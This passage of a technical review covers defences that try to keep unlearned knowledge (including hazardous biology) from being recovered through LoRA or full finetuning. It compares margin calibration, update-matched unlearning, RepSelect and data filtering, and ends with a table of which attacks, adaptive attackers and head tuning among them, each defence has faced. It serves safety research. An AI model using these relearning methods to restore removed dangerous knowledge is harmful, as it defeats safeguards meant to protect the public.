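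Li and colleagues report that a TOFU answer to a different question shares about 20 per cent of the correct answer's wording, by a closely related measure, so a fluent but wrong answer should score around 0.2. A score of 0.025 suggests that the model isn't writing normal sentences. In one published example, a calibrated model answered a question about an author's name with a string of question marks. After finetuning with LoRA, it replied in a proper sentence but still failed to give the name, whereas the uncalibrated model correctly named Hsiao Yun-Hwa. Some of the rise from 0.025 to 0.272 may likewise be the return of ordinary sentences rather than of facts. Running the same finetuning on the retrained reference would help to distinguish the two.

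By the same reasoning, the raw gaps seem to understate how well the defence works on facts in some rows and overstate it in others. NPO fell from 0.35 to 0.25, most of the way down to the level of a wrong answer. UNDIAL stayed at 0.28 and was the only method that calibration usually failed to push below the reference.

Yin and colleagues call full finetuning the strongest attack in their experiments, but rank-8 LoRA did at least as well with the same 20 questions. Averaged over all 14 unlearning methods, uncalibrated models scored 0.41 after LoRA and 0.40 after full finetuning, while calibrated models scored 0.18 and 0.13. The gap among calibrated models could again be due to fluency.

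### What the calibration costs

Calibration damages the model. On TOFU's summary measure of what the model should still know, the average over 14 methods fell from 0.27 to 0.11. The model unlearned with RMU fell to zero and was also among the hardest to restore. General knowledge survived better in larger models. At 3 and 8 billion parameters, 11 of the 14 stayed within three points of their earlier accuracy on the MMLU exam, but one of the others dropped from 67 per cent to 24, about chance.

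Calibration also doesn't make the model resemble one that never saw the data. At the smallest size, the average margin ended 31 units below that of the retrained reference, far lower than necessary. The calibrated model has so little confidence in the forgotten answers that an observer can tell which texts it has unlearned.

The main version of the method takes its target margins from a model retrained without the forget set, but a developer who has such a model could publish it instead. Yin and colleagues therefore tried a version that uses the original model. Its average score after LoRA finetuning was 0.20, compared with 0.18 for the main version, and it caused slightly more damage.

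They also offer a bound that would settle the question of transfer if it were tight enough. Let $\Delta_0$ be the gap between the defended model's margin and the reference, which is negative when the defence has worked, and let $s$ be the largest distance that one finetuning step may move the weights. After $N$ steps,

$$\Delta_N\le \Delta_0+NGs+\tfrac12 LNs^2+c,$$

where $G$ is the steepest slope of the margin in the region that finetuning explores, $L$ limits how fast the slope can change and $c$ is below 0.1. The bound does not mention which parameters train, so it covers LoRA and full finetuning alike. If the right-hand side stays below zero, no finetuning with steps of that size can raise the margin back to the reference.

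The guarantee never applied in practice. The calibrated gradient-ascent model started about 91 units below the reference, and the bound allowed a rise of 12,641. The measured rise under rank-8 LoRA was 102. These figures come from different samples of questions, but they suggest that even this large gap had closed after 20 steps. The evidence for protection therefore comes from the finetuning runs that failed, not from the theorem. One of those runs was designed with knowledge of the defence and trained LoRA directly to raise the margin. It did no better than ordinary LoRA, with an average score of 0.15 against 0.18.

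### Rehearsing the finetuning in advance

*Update-matched unlearning*, the method of Li and colleagues, returns to TAR's idea of simulating the attack but tries to preserve the model's ability to learn. In each round, a temporary LoRA adapter relearns some of the forgotten answers on a copy of the defended model. The method records the resulting change in the weights, $\Delta$, after 5, 10 and 20 steps. It then adds $\Delta$ to the defended model $\theta_\phi$ and trains $\phi$, the defence's own weights, to reduce

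$$\mathcal L_F(\theta_\phi+\Delta)+\lambda\,\mathcal L_R(\theta_\phi+\Delta).$$

The first term trains the model so that the forget set stays unlearned even after the update. The second keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to those of a reference model. Li and colleagues' main change is to apply the same update $\Delta$ to the reference model too.

Suppose ordinary learning raises the probability of a token in a retained answer from 0.6 to 0.8. The gradient on the token's score is the model's probability minus the reference's. With the old model as the reference, the gradient is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and training pushes the probability back down. With an updated reference, it is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so training does not undo the increase.

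An ablation by Li and colleagues supports the argument. They used a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had unlearned two TOFU authors by gradient ascent with retain-set training. They finetuned it on a tenth of the forgotten questions and tested it on the rest. Separately, they trained the unlearned model to classify news stories. All scores are percentages.

| Defence | Recovered answers (ROUGE-L) | Accuracy on news |
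|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 82.0 |
| Rehearsal, old reference | 23.9 | 78.9 |
| Rehearsal, updated reference | 25.0 | 85.2 |

The two defences resisted recovery equally well, but the news scores show that one had also made its model slower to learn. The two models scored within a point of each other before the news training, so the difference arose during it. Any defence tested only on recovery could have the same problem without it being noticed, and a higher learning rate or a longer run might overcome protection that comes from slow learning.

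The remaining recovery depended heavily on the original unlearning method. The next table gives scores for the same Llama model after finetuning on a tenth of the forget set, without and with the defence. FaithUn consists of multiple-choice questions about real people the model learned about in pretraining. KLUE is an unlearning method that changes only the neurons that seem most responsible for the facts.

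| Unlearning method | TOFU (ROUGE-L, %) | FaithUn (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 45.4 → 25.0 | 48.1 → 11.1 |
| RMU | 88.0 → 52.3 | 52.6 → 15.8 |
| KLUE | 43.7 → 24.0 | 57.1 → 12.7 |
| NPO | 18.2 → 15.1 | 8.5 → 4.5 |

On TOFU, the defence brought scores for two of the methods close to the 20 per cent expected from a wrong answer, but left the RMU model well above that level. The NPO model scored no better than a wrong answer would even without the defence, so there was no recovery for the defence to prevent.

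The FaithUn results matter because they concern facts from pretraining, which Deeb and Roger found harder to erase than invented ones, but they are harder to interpret. Before finetuning, every unlearned model scored zero, while the benchmark counts a fact as forgotten at 33 per cent accuracy. A model that knew nothing would sometimes guess right. A model that never does has probably learned to avoid the correct option, which requires some knowledge of which option is correct. An accuracy of 11 per cent after finetuning therefore shows that the avoidance survived, but the model may still know the fact.

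Li and colleagues tested whether a defence rehearsed against LoRA also works against full finetuning. The rehearsal used rank 8 on the attention matrices alone, so it did not include changes to the feed-forward layers. The test used TOFU, the 3-billion-parameter Llama and all four unlearning methods. They finetuned every weight on a tenth of the forget set, on three tenths, and on ordinary instructions that contained none of it. The defended model recovered less of the unlearned knowledge in all twelve comparisons. This is evidence of transfer, although the text gives only the direction of the differences, not their size. They did not repeat the test on FaithUn or on their second model, and they leave attackers who know about the defence to future work.

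### Avoiding the directions that finetuning uses

Margin calibration and update-matched unlearning both change what the model is trained to do. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) instead restricts the directions in which unlearning can change the weights.

Their reasoning is close to that of the study of dominant and minor components described earlier. The directions in which activations vary most on the forget set are mostly shared with harmless text. On biology questions, these directions correspond to words such as "virus" and common English words like "the", while the weaker directions respond to narrower content. Sondej and colleagues simulated an attacker who finetunes Llama 3.1 8B for 50 steps. The 50 strongest directions accounted for 34 per cent of the attacker's weight change within the directions they analysed, and for between 33 and 41 per cent of the change made by four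 common unlearning methods. Ordinary unlearning therefore changes the weights along the same directions as later finetuning, which overwrites those changes.

RepSelect damps the strong directions before it applies the unlearning update. It finds the 512 strongest directions $v_i$ of the weight gradient, with strengths $\lambda_i$, and replaces each activation $a$ by

$$a'=a-\sum_{i}\Big(1-\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\Big)\langle a,v_i\rangle v_i.$$

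If an activation has the value 3 along each of three directions with strengths 10, 5 and 1, the damped values are 0.3, 0.6 and 3. RepSelect damps the gradients that flow back from the output in the same way. Its share along the 50 strongest directions was about 6 per cent.

Sondej and colleagues ran tests on three models and five datasets, three about knowledge and two about tendencies (flattery and abusive text about animals). Each unlearning method had to stop once it had changed the model's predictions on ordinary text by a small fixed amount. An attacker then finetuned the model for ten epochs on related material that excluded the test items, and the researchers recorded the attacker's best result during that finetuning. RepSelect reduced the final probability of the unwanted answers, relative to a model that had unlearned nothing, by 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five other methods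 did.

That ratio overstates the difference, because some of the other methods barely lowered the probability even before the attack when kept within the limit on side effects, and dividing by a very small reduction gives a large number. The absolute results differ between knowledge and tendencies. The table shows the average probability per token that Llama 3.1 8B gave to the unwanted answers after RepSelect.

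| Dataset | Before the attack | After ordinary finetuning | After finetuning by an informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| Abuse of animals | 0.128 | 0.178 | 0.138 |

The biology answers remained very unlikely after finetuning. On the abuse data, finetuning undid a good part of the unlearning, leaving the probability of each token only about 13 per cent lower. Sondej and colleagues note that these reductions compound over a long answer, since $0.87^{50}$ is about 0.001 for 50 tokens, but that figure applies to one exact string, and a paraphrase would be just as useful to an attacker.

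The informed attacker in the last column knows how RepSelect works. It estimates the strong directions from its own data and trains only in the weak ones, where RepSelect made its changes. It recovered less than ordinary finetuning did, on this model and on a second one. This is somewhat reassuring, but the attacker had to give up the strong directions, where finetuning normally makes the most progress. The result rules out only this way of using knowledge of RepSelect, and Sondej and colleagues invite others to design more.

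The RepSelect paper describes its main attack as full finetuning and does not compare it with LoRA in the main experiments. A comparison would help because the argument for RepSelect depends on where an attacker's changes fall. The 34 per cent figure was measured for one attacker after 50 steps. If the rule for dominant and minor components holds here, the weak directions do recover, but slowly, so a much longer run or a higher learning rate could matter more than the choice between LoRA and full finetuning.

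Sondej and colleagues also tested prompts that contained five examples of the unwanted behaviour. On Llama, RepSelect reduced the score on hazardous biology from 0.517 to 0.001, while the next best method reduced it to 0.148. But they tuned each method's settings separately for this test and for the finetuning attack, so the two sets of results come from differently tuned models. The results show that RepSelect can resist each attack when tuned for it, but not that one published model would resist both.

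### Models that never had the knowledge

All of these defences try to keep knowledge hidden or hard to reach. If the model never had the knowledge, no finetuning method can recover it, and the choice of method affects only how fast the model learns it.

In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, a small model trained without biology articles took far longer to learn the subject than an RMU model took to relearn it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering at a larger scale. They removed text about biological threats from the pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. These models resisted finetuning on such text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over existing unlearning and safety methods, with no loss of unrelated abilities.

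That is a much harder test than the 20 questions or ten short epochs used elsewhere in this section, and the explanation for the resistance does not depend on the attacker's learning rate or adapter. However, O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it in the prompt. Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, so it can't help a developer who receives a deletion request afterwards. Deleting a region chosen in advance, as in gradient routing, gave similar resistance in Shilov and colleagues' small models but has the same drawback.

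### Which tests are missing

The most obvious gap in the testing is head tuning. Yin and colleagues list a linear probe on the last layer among their tests but report no score for it in their main results. The main experiments on the other two new defences include no such test. In image classifiers, a new output layer was often enough to expose knowledge that the model's own outputs had hidden. Margin calibration and update-matched unlearning both train on the model's own outputs, so they could lower the probability of every forgotten answer and still leave the final features informative.

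The test would take little compute. Researchers could freeze the rest of the model, train a scoring layer on some of the forgotten questions, and test it on others. For TOFU, they could repeat this with the retrained models that Yin and colleagues already use as references.

The table sets out which defence faced which test. A dash means that the main experiments discussed here include no such test.

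| Defence | New head, frozen model | LoRA | Full finetuning | Prompts | Attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR, as tested by Che and colleagues | – | Yes, pooled with full finetuning | Yes, pooled with LoRA | Yes | – |
| Margin calibration | Listed, no score in the main results | Ranks 8 and 32 | Yes | Soft prompts | Yes, with LoRA |
| Update-matched unlearning | – | Yes, presumably in the main tests | One model, TOFU only | – | – |
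| RepSelect | – | – | Yes, as its developers describe it | Five or ten examples, tuned separately | Yes, two models and two datasets |
| Region deleted after training, as tested by Shilov and colleagues | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Filtered training data, as tested by Shilov and colleagues | – | – | Yes | – | – |
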